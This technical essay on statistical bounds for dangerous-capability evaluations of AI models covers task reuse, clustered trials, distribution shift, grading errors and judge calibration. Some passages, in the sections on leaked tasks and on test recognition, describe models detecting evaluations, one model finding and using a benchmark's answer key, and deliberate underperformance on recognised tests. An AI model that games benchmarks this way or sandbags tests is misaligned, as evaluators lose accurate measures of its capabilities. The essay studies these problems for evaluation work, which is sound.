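After a search that was given ten exact scores, seven fresh tasks give a tighter bound than the 100 used ones. The fresh tasks also cost less to run, because a repaired bound still requires running the final configuration on all 100 used tasks. At $200 per task, that costs $20,000, compared with $1,400 for the seven fresh tasks.

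Correcting the bound for reuse is better than writing new tasks when the correction leaves the bound unchanged, as it does for the highest scorer from a fixed list, safeguards tested in a fixed order, or an unbroken series of clean runs with no other feedback. It can also be better when new tasks take a long time to write. Specialists might need many months to build fifty new simulated networks, so a developer who has chosen from 20 listed configurations may reasonably accept a bound of 5.8% instead. When the test uses thousands of short prompts, the correction for a modest list is too small to matter. But if someone has read the held-out transcripts and rewritten the agent in response, only fresh tasks will give a useful bound.

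## What else can separate the held-out results from the rate the bound is about?

Even if nobody has tuned on the held-out tasks, the exact bound assumes that the trials are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Repeated attempts and near-identical tasks violate independence, and real attacks may come from a different population than the test tasks.

### Twenty families, ten attempts each

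Suppose an evaluator builds 20 simulated networks, lets the model attack each one ten times, and sees no successes. Treating the 200 attempts as independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its success rate. But if the model either always breaks into a given network or never does, nine of the ten attempts on each network add no information. The evaluator then has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 13.9%.

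The error can put the upper bound below the true rate. If a model breaks into 5% of networks on every attempt and never breaks into the others, it will fail on all 20 test networks 36% of the time, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of 1.5%. The error can also make the lower bound too high. If the model breaks into one test network on all ten attempts and into no others, counting 10 successes in 200 trials gives a lower bound of 2.7%, while counting 1 success in 20 networks gives 0.26%.

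A family here means any group of trials whose outcomes tend to agree, such as repeated attempts at one task, variants of one template, or tasks built around the same software flaw. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this agreement as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families. It is 0 if trials in the same family agree no more than trials in different families, and 1 if trials in the same family always agree. With $m$ trials per family, the variance of the average score is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all trials were independent.

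In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured $\rho$ by running search agents up to 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models and difficulty levels on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. At those values, 200 attempts on 20 tasks estimate the average about as precisely as 25 to 54 independent trials. The paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of attempts. For a claim about the wider population of tasks, that formula is right only if $\rho$ is zero. With 64 attempts per task and $\rho=0.6$, the standard error it gives is too small by a factor of about six.

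After a clean run, the evaluator can't estimate $\rho$, because the outcomes are all identical and there is no variance to divide up. Using a value from another model or benchmark would add an assumption to the safety claim.

### Bounds that allow for families

The 13.9% bound needs no such assumption. If the chance of success on an attempt in a given family is $r$, the chance that all ten attempts fail is at most the chance that the first one fails, $1-r$. Averaged over families, that is $1-p$. Since the 20 families are independent draws,

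$$\Pr(\text{no success in 20 families})\le(1-p)^{20},$$

however the attempts within a family depend on each other. Setting the right-hand side equal to 5% gives 13.9%.

When there are some successes, the evaluator can reduce each family to one outcome and apply the exact bound to those outcomes. Suppose the model solves one network on 3 of its 10 attempts and never solves the other 19. If a family counts as a success when any attempt succeeds, the result is 1 of 20 and the upper bound is 21.6%. The evaluator could instead average the attempts in each family and use a bound for scores between 0 and 1, such as the relative-entropy bound. The average score is then 1.5% and the upper bound is 18.6%. Treating the attempts as 3 successes in 200 would give 3.8%, which is not a valid bound. The evaluator has to choose how to score each family before seeing the results.

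Repeated attempts on each network are still useful because they support a stronger claim with the same bound. If one attempt on each of 20 networks fails, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success in a single attempt at a new network is 13.9%. If all ten attempts on each network fail, the same bound applies to the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a new network.

The evaluator needs more families to lower the bound itself. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point about averages. With 400 runs in total, and five times as much variance between tasks as within them, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each have a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. In the clean-run example, 200 different networks attacked once each would justify the 1.5% bound. This would take about the same amount of computing, but someone would have to build 180 more networks.

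#### Cluster-corrected standard errors

The common remedy in benchmark reports is a cluster-corrected standard error, which adds a term to the usual formula for the correlation within each family. It corrects the variance when there are many families, but it doesn't guarantee coverage with 20. If the model never succeeds, the corrected interval shrinks to a point, as the ordinary normal interval does. If the model breaks into one of the 20 networks every time and never into the others, the corrected one-sided upper bound is 13.0%, while the exact bound on family outcomes is 21.6%. A model that always breaks into 14% of networks and never into the rest would break into at most one of the 20 in 21% of tests, and the corrected bound would then be too low.

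Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that neither plain nor cluster-corrected normal-approximation intervals had correct coverage in small tests. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had correct coverage when the data were drawn from its own prior.

Economists have studied the problem for longer. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to the method, warns that the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of clusters and how evenly they are sized, so 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones are in effect only 5. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) examines a popular method for estimating policy effects. When a policy had reached only a few clusters, tests based on asymptotic or bootstrap standard errors rejected between 30% and 40% of the time. A jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one cluster left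 out at a time, was much more reliable but could still reject too often.

#### Splitting by family

Families also matter when a developer splits tasks into tuning and held-out sets. Suppose a developer has 20 types of jailbreak (a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards) with ten variants each, tunes a filter on five randomly chosen variants of each type, and holds out the other five. A filter that has learned to recognise the 20 types may block all 100 held-out prompts. Even with the random split, the resulting bound of 2.95% covers only new variants of those 20 types, and attackers who invent a new type might get through half the time.

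The remedy is to assign each family of related tasks entirely to tuning or entirely to the final test. If the developer's 160 cyber tasks are 32 families of five, 12 families go to tuning and 20 to the final test. The split is still 60 tasks and 100 tasks, but a run with no successes now gives an upper bound of 13.9%, because the bound is calculated from 20 families instead of 100 tasks. Someone has to decide what counts as a family before any run, and it is safer to group too broadly than too narrowly. For example, twenty networks built from the same vulnerable template may be a single family.

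The guarantee for one future trial, which needs only exchangeability, changes in the same way. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) notes that an outcome from a new group is not exchangeable with pooled data containing several outcomes from one group. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) derives a hierarchical form of exchangeability for such data. If the families are exchangeable, the chance of seeing no success in 20 families and then a success on the first attempt in a new family is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. Treating all 200 attempts as exchangeable would give a bound of 0.5%.

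### When real tasks differ from tested ones

The bound on $p$ covers only the test population $D$. We write $D^*$ for the tasks the model will encounter in reality and $p^*$ for its success rate on them. For now, we assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of tasks changes but the model's chance of success on a given task, $q(t)$, stays the same.

The difference between the two rates is largest if the model succeeds on exactly those tasks that are more common in reality:

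$$p^*-p=\sum_t q(t)\,[D^*(t)-D(t)]\le\sum_{t:\,D^*(t)>D(t)}[D^*(t)-D(t)]=\mathrm{TV}(D,D^*).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one population into the other. The real rate is therefore at most the tested rate plus this distance. Alternatively, if no task is more than $B$ times as common in reality as in the test, then

$$p^*=\sum_t q(t)D^*(t)\le B\sum_t q(t)D(t)=Bp.$$

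For a clean run on 300 independent tasks, the upper bound on $p$ is 1%. If $B=5$, the bound on the real rate is 5%. More testing can offset a factor like this. With 1,497 clean trials, the bound falls below 0.2% for the tested rate and below 1% for the real rate. An additive distance, however, remains in the bound regardless of the number of trials. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is 10%, the bound on the real rate stays above 10% however many tasks the model fails.

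Neither inequality can be improved without knowing more about the model. If one kind of task makes up 1% of the test population and 5% of the real one, and the model always solves that kind and nothing else, the real rate is five times the tested rate. If a kind of real task never appears in the test population, $B$ is infinite, but the evaluator can combine the two rules. If tasks that are more than $B$ times as common in reality as in the test population make up at most a share $\eta$ of real tasks, then $p^*\le Bp+\eta$. With $B=5$ and $\eta=2\%$, the clean run on 300 tasks gives a bound of 7%.

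### Reweighting the results

If the evaluator knows the ratio $w(t)=D^*(t)/D(t)$ for each task, and not just a cap on it, they can use methods that weight the results. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the $n$ held-out scores and the future score equal weight when it sets its threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) instead weights each score by $w$, which restores the guarantee for a future trial from $D^*$.

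Suppose an evaluator with 300 held-out tasks wants a 99% guarantee. The method then returns a finite threshold only if the future task carries no more than 1% of the total weight. If the held-out weights add up to 300 and the future task has weight 1, it carries 1/301 of the total, or 0.3%, so the threshold is finite. If the future task has weight 5, it carries 5/305, or 1.6%, so the threshold is infinite and the method can't exclude a success on that task.

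Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with an artificial shift in the test conditions. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of outcomes after the shift. With the true weights, coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from run to run because weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb for that size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. If 30 of 300 tasks have weight 5 and the other 270 have weight 0.56, the effective size is about 108.

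*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for bounding the rate itself that works at any sample size. It keeps each held-out task with probability $w(t)/b$, where $b$ is a cap on the weights, and discards the rest. The kept tasks are independent draws from $D^*$, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to them. On average, the method keeps $1/b$ of the tasks. With 300 tasks and $b=5$, it keeps about 60, and a clean run on those gives a bound of 4.9%, almost the same as multiplying the 1% bound from a clean run on all 300 by 5.

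Knowing the individual weights helps when the model has some successes on tasks that are rare in reality. Suppose it solves 3 of the 300, all with weight 0.56. The exact bound on the tested rate is 2.6%, and multiplying by 5 gives 12.8%. The sampling method keeps each of those three tasks with probability 11%, so 70% of the time it discards all three and the bound is about 4.9%. The evaluator may make this random selection only once, because repeating it until all the successes are discarded would invalidate the guarantee.

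#### Shift of unknown size

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask what remains of the conformal guarantee when nobody knows the ratios. Their method gives held-out trial $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance, for example lower weights for older tasks. If the trials are independent and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between trial $i$ and the future one, coverage falls short of its target by at most

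$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i-d_i^2)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose 50 recent cyber tasks are each at a distance of 5% from next year's attacks, and 50 older ones are each at 40%. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 37 percentage points. Giving the older tasks zero weight reduces this to 10 points but leaves only 50 tasks. If every held-out task comes from the same population, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Replacing one future draw from $D$ with a draw from $D^*$ changes any probability by at most $d = \mathrm{TV}(D,D^*)$, so the loss of coverage is at most $d$ rather than $2d-d^2$. The result of Barber and colleagues is therefore most useful when the population drifts over time. On Australian electricity use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for long stretches, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

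The fixed weights do no harm if there is no shift, whereas the method of Tibshirani and colleagues needs the right ratios. But the evaluator can't calculate the loss without knowing the distances, so the formula mainly shows which assumption a claim depends on.

#### Why nobody knows B

Measuring $B$ requires knowing both populations, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually know neither. Experts write most of the tasks by hand and favour ones that fit in a container, finish within hours and have a clear success condition. Such tasks are not drawn from any distribution $D$, and few people have a sample of what attackers will attempt.

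A sample would not be enough anyway, because $B$ is the largest ratio over all tasks, and the largest ratios tend to belong to tasks that are rare in the test. A kind of attack that makes up 0.1% of the test population and 1% of the real population has a ratio of 10, but a sample of 300 test tasks will contain no examples of it 74% of the time. Park and colleagues allow for uncertain weights by taking the worst case over a confidence region, but building that region requires unlabelled examples from the real population and assumptions about how smoothly the ratio varies.

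Attackers also react to the model. If they discover a task it can do, they will repeat that task, and it will make up a larger share of real attacks. No value of $B$ estimated before release accounts for this. An evaluator can still choose a value, defend it and report the resulting bound as a claim that other experts can dispute, such as "At most 5%, if no kind of attack is more than five times as common in reality as in our test."

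### Several environments at once

Sometimes the evaluator can list the populations that matter. A developer might want success rates for attacks on ten companies' networks, each with its own mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues work out how many trials it takes to estimate the rates in $m$ known environments, all to within $\varepsilon$ of their true values.

If the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials must grow in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, so the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. Finding only the highest of the $m$ rates is no easier. If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw tasks from a single mixture $Q$ and reuse every result for all of them. To estimate the rate in environment $E_i$, each result counts $E_i(t)/Q(t)$ times. The mean square of these weights is $1+\chi^2(E_i\|Q)$, where

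$$\chi^2(E_i\|Q)=\sum_t\frac{E_i(t)^2}{Q(t)}-1$$

is the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared radius $V$ is the largest of the $m$ divergences when the evaluator chooses $Q$ to make that largest value as small as possible.

The protocol divides the results into blocks, averages the weighted results in each block and takes the median of the averages. A single block is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 1/8 if it is large enough, the median is off only if about half the blocks are, and a union bound covers the $m$ environments. The total number of trials is of order

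$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose that 90% of the tasks at each of the ten companies come from one shared pool and 10% are unique to that company. The best mixture takes 74% of its tasks from the shared pool, and $1+V$ is about 1.5. If the companies had no tasks in common, $1+V$ would be 10.

Wu and colleagues also show that most of this formula is necessary. The factor $\ln m$ is unavoidable even when $V$ is at most 1. The factor $V$ is unavoidable for evaluators who draw from a fixed mixture, as long as no environment puts far more weight on very rare tasks than the mixture does, and a similar result holds for adaptive testing. It is not known whether the condition on rare tasks can be dropped. If the collection of environments is infinite, the evaluator can estimate the rates for a finite set chosen so that every environment in the collection is within $\varepsilon/2$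 of a member of the set in total variation.

The theorem describes how the required number of trials grows, but it is not practical for small tests. To estimate the ten rates to within one percentage point, each block in the proof would need about 118,000 trials. For a clean run, the rule with the factor $B$ needs far fewer. If the mixture takes 47% of its tasks from the shared pool and the rest equally from the ten unique pools, no task is more than 1.9 times as common at any company as in the test. A clean run on 300 tasks then bounds the success rate at each of the ten companies by 1.9%. This needs no correction for making ten claims, because all ten follow from one bound on the rate in the mixture. With 30 tasks per company and a union bound, the limit would be 16.2%.

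All of this assumes that the evaluator knows each environment's mix of tasks exactly, as Wu and colleagues state.

### Leaked tasks and changed models

Weighting corrects only for a different mix of tasks. It can't help when $q(t)$ itself differs between the test and reality.

One cause is contamination, where test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. This usually makes the measured rate too high. If 10 of 100 tasks leaked and the model solves only those, the lower bound is 5.5%, though the model may be unable to solve any new task. The upper bound is conservative in this case. An evaluator who can identify the leaked tasks without looking at the results may drop them, which leaves 0 of 90 and an upper bound of 3.3%. A memorised solution is still a capability if attackers face the same problem, as with a published exploit for software that many people haven't updated.

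Contamination makes the upper bound too low when developers train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a public safety test. The model may then refuse all 520 requests in AdvBench but comply with similar ones that were not in its training data.

A model can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it inferred from the questions' style that they came from a benchmark. It then worked out which benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Keeping the tasks out of the training data would not have prevented this.

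The model may also change. Evaluators who test through a company's interface often can't see whether the company has updated the model, its filters or its default settings. Suppose the model changes halfway through a run of 100 tasks, and both versions fail every task they attempt. The 2.95% bound still holds for the average of the two versions' rates because, for a given average, an unbroken run of failures is most probable when the rates are equal. But the newer version attempted only 50 tasks, so the bound on its rate is 5.8%. Evaluators can avoid this by running all the held-out tasks on a snapshot that the company agrees not to change.

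### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, held-out trials and real ones are no longer exchangeable, because swapping a test trial with a real one changes the probabilities. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not fix this. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate in test-like contexts minus the rate in ordinary use, and prove that an average score over both can't reveal it. In an equal mix of the two, a model that always succeeds in tests and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that succeeds half the time in both.

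Models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best, so current models are probably better still.

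These scores imply a minimum total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts. A model's AUROC can't exceed $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$, no matter how it scores the transcripts, so an AUROC of 0.89 requires a distance of at least 0.53. Adding that distance to a bound of 1% raises it to 54%, which is useless. Part of the distance comes from differences in what people ask for rather than from signs of testing, since the real transcripts were mostly coding sessions and chats from public sources.

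Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Developers also check whether models recognize tests unprompted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary traffic, except in the jailbreak evaluation, but warns that failing to mention a test is not evidence that a model is unaware of it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

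It is less clear whether recognising a test lowers a model's success on dangerous tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. That result is about how a model tends to behave, not what it is able to do. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording made its reasoning much longer but had little consistent effect on accuracy.

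Deliberate failure can make the tested rate lower than the real rate. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests, fails those on purpose, and is equally likely to recognise tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. Its real rate is then the tested rate divided by $1-r$. A 1% bound on the tested rate becomes a bound on the real rate of 1.35% if $r=26\%$ and 10% if $r=90\%$. If the model recognises every test, its real rate could be anything.

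Evaluators can try to measure the effect by running the same tasks in realistic and test-like settings. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, a coding agent, to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. It acknowledges that clues in the task may be unavoidable for high-stakes risks, because models are probably not yet deployed on such tasks and could reasonably suspect a test. Without a realistic version of the task for comparison, evaluators have to state in their claim that they assume the model tried as hard in the test as it would in real use.

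### Claims about every task

Some safety claims, such as "the model will not help with any request of this kind", are about every task rather than the average one. Wu and colleagues proved that testing can't, in general, support such a claim, even when every task is known and the model never changes.

Suppose each task consists of $n$ yes-or-no choices, so there are $2^n$ tasks, and the model either succeeds or fails on each. The evaluator may run any $T$ tasks, choosing each based on earlier results, and then estimates how many tasks the model can solve. The theorem covers all models that a logic circuit of a given size can represent, where the size need only be a modest multiple of $n$. If $T(2M+1)\le 2^{n-2}$, no evaluator can estimate that number to within $M$ with probability 2/3 for every such model.

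The proof compares a model that solves nothing with one that solves a block of $2M+1$ consecutive tasks at a random position. A small circuit can represent the block, since it only has to check whether the task's number lies between two limits. The $T$ tests include a task from the block with probability at most 1/4. If they include none, both models fail every test, and the evaluator must give the same answer for both. Their true counts differ by $2M+1$, so that answer is off by more than $M$ for at least one of them. If each model is equally likely, the evaluator is wrong with probability at least $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac38$, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

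With 40 choices there are about 1.1 trillion tasks. After a million clean tests, the evaluator can't distinguish a model that solves nothing from one that solves about 275,000 tasks. This is consistent with the bound on the rate, because a million clean random trials put the rate below 3 in a million, which still allows for about 3.3 million solvable tasks.

A guarantee for every task is possible if the evaluator knows enough about the model's structure. Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example, which indicate whether a chosen set of the $n$ choices contains an odd number of yeses. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would detect a wrong one with probability above 99.9%. Nobody has shown that language models have such a structure, and Wu and colleagues expect the impossibility result to extend to them.

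## How do grading errors change the bound?

The bounds so far assume that every run is scored correctly. When a task has no automatic check, evaluators usually have a second AI model, the judge, read each output and flag apparent successes. The judge will miss some real successes and flag some failures, so the fraction of runs it flags is not the capability rate.

Let $q$ be the probability that the judge flags a run. Its sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it flags a success, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability that it flags a failure. Every flagged run is one or the other, so

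$$q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this relationship, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests.

### An upper bound that ignores false alarms

The term $(1-p)f$ cannot be negative, so $ps\le q$ and therefore $p\le q/s$. The evaluator can bound $q$ from the held-out runs and $s$ from a calibration set of runs that people have confirmed as successes. If the upper bound $U_q$ is false with probability at most $\delta_1$ and the lower bound $L_s$ with probability at most $\delta_2$, the union bound gives

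$$\Pr\!\left(p\le \frac{U_q}{L_s}\right)\ge 1-\delta_1-\delta_2.$$

Suppose a judge flags 2 of 200 independent runs, and in calibration it caught 45 of 50 confirmed successes. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally between the two bounds puts the flag rate $q$ at no more than about 3.6% and the judge's sensitivity $s$ at no less than about 78%, so the true success rate $p$ is at most about 4.6% at 95% confidence. An evaluator who decides beforehand to allocate 4 percentage points to $q$ and 1 to $s$ gets a bound of 4.3%. Treating the judge as error-free would have given 3.1%.

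The bound is valid whatever the false-alarm rate, but false alarms make it loose. A judge that flags 1% of failures will flag two runs in 200, on average, even if the model can do nothing dangerous. Having people read every flagged run fixes this. The probability of a confirmed flag is $ps$, so the bound can be computed from confirmed flags alone. If both flags are mistakes, the count is 0 of 200 and the bound falls to 2.3%. Nobody needs to read the unflagged runs, because dividing by the sensitivity already allows for successes among them. The evaluator has to plan this review in advance, and if the reviewers might reject real successes, the calibration has to cover both the judge and the reviewers.

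Estimating the false-alarm rate and subtracting it helps less. The upper bound becomes $(U_q-L_f)/(L_s-L_f)$, where $L_f$ is a lower bound on $f$, and the error allowance has to cover three bounds. If the judge flagged 2 of 100 confirmed failures, splitting the allowance equally gives an upper bound of 4.7%, slightly worse than the bound that ignores false alarms.

A claim of danger relies on a lower bound on $p$, and missed successes don't invalidate that bound because $ps$ is never larger than $p$. Two confirmed successes in 200 runs give a 95% lower bound of 0.18% on $p$, however many others the judge missed.

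### Confirmed successes are scarce

*Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises validating a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. For a dangerous capability, almost all runs in such a sample will be failures. If the model succeeds on 1% of runs, people would have to read about 5,000 runs to find 50 successes, and if it never succeeds, they would find none.

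The table shows how the number of confirmed successes affects the bound when the judge caught all of them and then flagged none of 200 held-out runs.

| Confirmed successes, all caught | Sensitivity is at least | 95% upper bound on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 48% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 69% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 83% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 93% | 2.0% |

The bound would be 1.5% with a perfect judge. Ten or twenty confirmed successes are enough for most purposes, if each comes from a different task family.

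Evaluators can measure the judge's sensitivity using successes from a stronger model, human experts, or the tested model working with hints. The resulting bound applies to successes like these. It also applies to the tested model's unaided successes only if the judge is as likely to detect them, which it might not be if the model tends to succeed by methods the judge doesn't recognise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's sensitivity can change from one model to another. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. An evaluator who used Qwen's figure to correct Gemma's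 upper bound would set that bound about a quarter too low.

The errors were larger when Fiedler used Qwen's calibration to correct for both misses and false alarms. The corrected estimate of Gemma's biology accuracy was 24%, against a true value of 77%. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This judge was poor at the task and barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers, so a good judge with a detailed rubric should vary less between models. On mathematics, this judge's sensitivity was 89% for Gemma and 95% for Qwen.

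If the evaluator has no confirmed successes from the model itself, they can state as a number how much more often the judge might miss this model's successes than the borrowed ones. In the example with 45 of 50 caught, the judge misses at most 22% of the borrowed successes. If it might miss this model's successes up to twice as often, its sensitivity is at least 56%, and the bound on $p$ rises from 4.6% to 6.3%.

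### Estimating the judge's error rates and correcting for them

Much of the literature on AI judges solves the equation for $p$ and substitutes estimates:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration.

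The estimator is unreliable when one kind of confirmed label is scarce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct for errors by a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue with only three confirmed out-of-catalogue items, three of the four corrected rates were negative. At low success rates, slightly overestimating the false-alarm rate also makes the corrected rate negative.

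The usual intervals around the estimate are also unreliable there. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem in a California survey of coronavirus antibodies, which found 50 positive tests among 3,300 people. The test had given 2 positives on 401 samples from before the epidemic and 103 on 122 samples from confirmed patients. In simulations at those rates and sample sizes, nominal 95% intervals from both the normal approximation and the bootstrap covered the true infection rate about 90% of the time.

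DiCiccio and colleagues also tested a method they call projection, which computes Clopper-Pearson intervals for all three rates and takes the most extreme infection rates compatible with them. Its coverage is guaranteed at any sample size and was practically 100% in the simulations, where its intervals were 46% longer than the normal ones. The quotient $U_q/L_s$ is a one-sided version of projection that sets the false-alarm rate to zero. Less conservative exact methods exist. Of the intervals tested in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), only the paper's own exact interval and one hybrid bootstrap performed satisfactorily at a prevalence of 0.4%.

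#### A test for certifying models with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether a model's rate of bad outputs is below a limit $p_0$. It takes a small set of the model's outputs with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's labels:

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled outputs and estimate $s$ and $f$.
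2. Convert the limit into a flag rate, $\hat q_0=\hat f+(\hat s-\hat f)\,p_0$.
3. Lower this threshold to allow for chance in both sets. With $N$ judge-labelled outputs, and $n_1$ bad and $n_0$ acceptable ones in the human-labelled set, the threshold at 5% error is
$$c=\hat q_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{N}+\frac{p_0^2\,\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p_0)^2\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_0}}.$$
4. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share than $c$ of the large set.

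Because humans label the model's own outputs, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates carry over from another model. But when successes are rare, $n_1$ is small. If the model succeeds on 0.5% of runs, a labeled set of 100 will contain no successes 61% of the time, and the evaluator then has no estimate of $s$.

The paper's abstract claims finite-sample control of false certifications, but the theorem only limits their probability to 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. If a set contains three successes and the judge catches all three with no false alarms, the estimated sensitivity is 100% and its estimated variance is zero, so the formula treats the judge as perfect. With a limit of 5% and 200 judged runs, it certifies any model with four or fewer flags. A judge that catches only half of all successes will catch three out of three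 12.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 5% will then pass 44% of the time. The quotient bound would not certify the model even with no flags, because with only three successes the bound would be 6.3%, above the 5% limit.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision when bad outputs are rare, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds in that case. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The false certification rate stayed near or below 5% in this simulation and on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. With a good judge, the test certified acceptable models more often than a test that used only the human labels.

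They also derive a condition for when the judge helps, which is hard to meet at low rates. For a limit of 1%, a true rate of 0.5% and a judge that catches 90% of successes, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.2%. Otherwise the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average over a large set of runs and correct it by the judge's average error on a small random sample that people have also labelled. If $J_i$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a flag) and $Y_i$ the human one, the estimate from $N$ automatic and $n$ human labels is

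$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde J_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i-Y_i),$$

where the tilde marks runs without human labels. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second average removes the judge's bias. It is precise when the judge and the people usually agree, since $J_i-Y_i$ then varies little.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes. If the capability rate is 30%, combining 10,000 of its labels with 100 human labels cuts the standard error from 4.6 percentage points, the figure for the human labels alone, to 2.0. If the rate is 1%, adding the judge's labels raises the standard error slightly, from 0.99 points to 1.05, because the judge's mistakes are about as common as the successes.

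A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, so in large samples it does no worse than using the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that automatic labels explaining a fraction $R^2$ of the variation in outcomes reduce the number of human labels needed by the same fraction. For the same judge, $R^2$ falls from 83% at a capability rate of 30% to 42% at 1% and 7% at 0.1%.

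Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the method to the evaluation of AI models. For estimating the accuracy of image classifiers, it was as effective as having about 50% more human labels. They used asymptotic intervals but note that finite-sample ones are possible. Later work shows that asymptotic intervals are risky when samples are small or lopsided. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that, in simulations with 20 human labels, one variant's intervals contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also chooses which cases people should label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events.

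The finite-sample version of Angelopoulos and colleagues' method splits the error allowance between two betting intervals, one for the judge's average and one for the correction. If the judge and the human graders agree on all 100 human-labelled runs, and the correction gets half of a 5% allowance, the correction's margin alone is about 8 percentage points. If the model failed all 100 runs, the human labels alone would give an upper bound of 2.95% on its success rate.

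No method can improve on that 2.95% bound without assuming something about the judge's sensitivity, because the judge might miss every success. In that case, 10,000 unflagged runs carry no information about $p$, and only the 100 human labels count. If the evaluator accepts the borrowed sensitivity of at least 78%, the upper bound on $p$ falls below 0.05% after 10,000 independent runs with no flags. This improvement depends on the judge catching this model's successes as reliably as it caught the borrowed ones.

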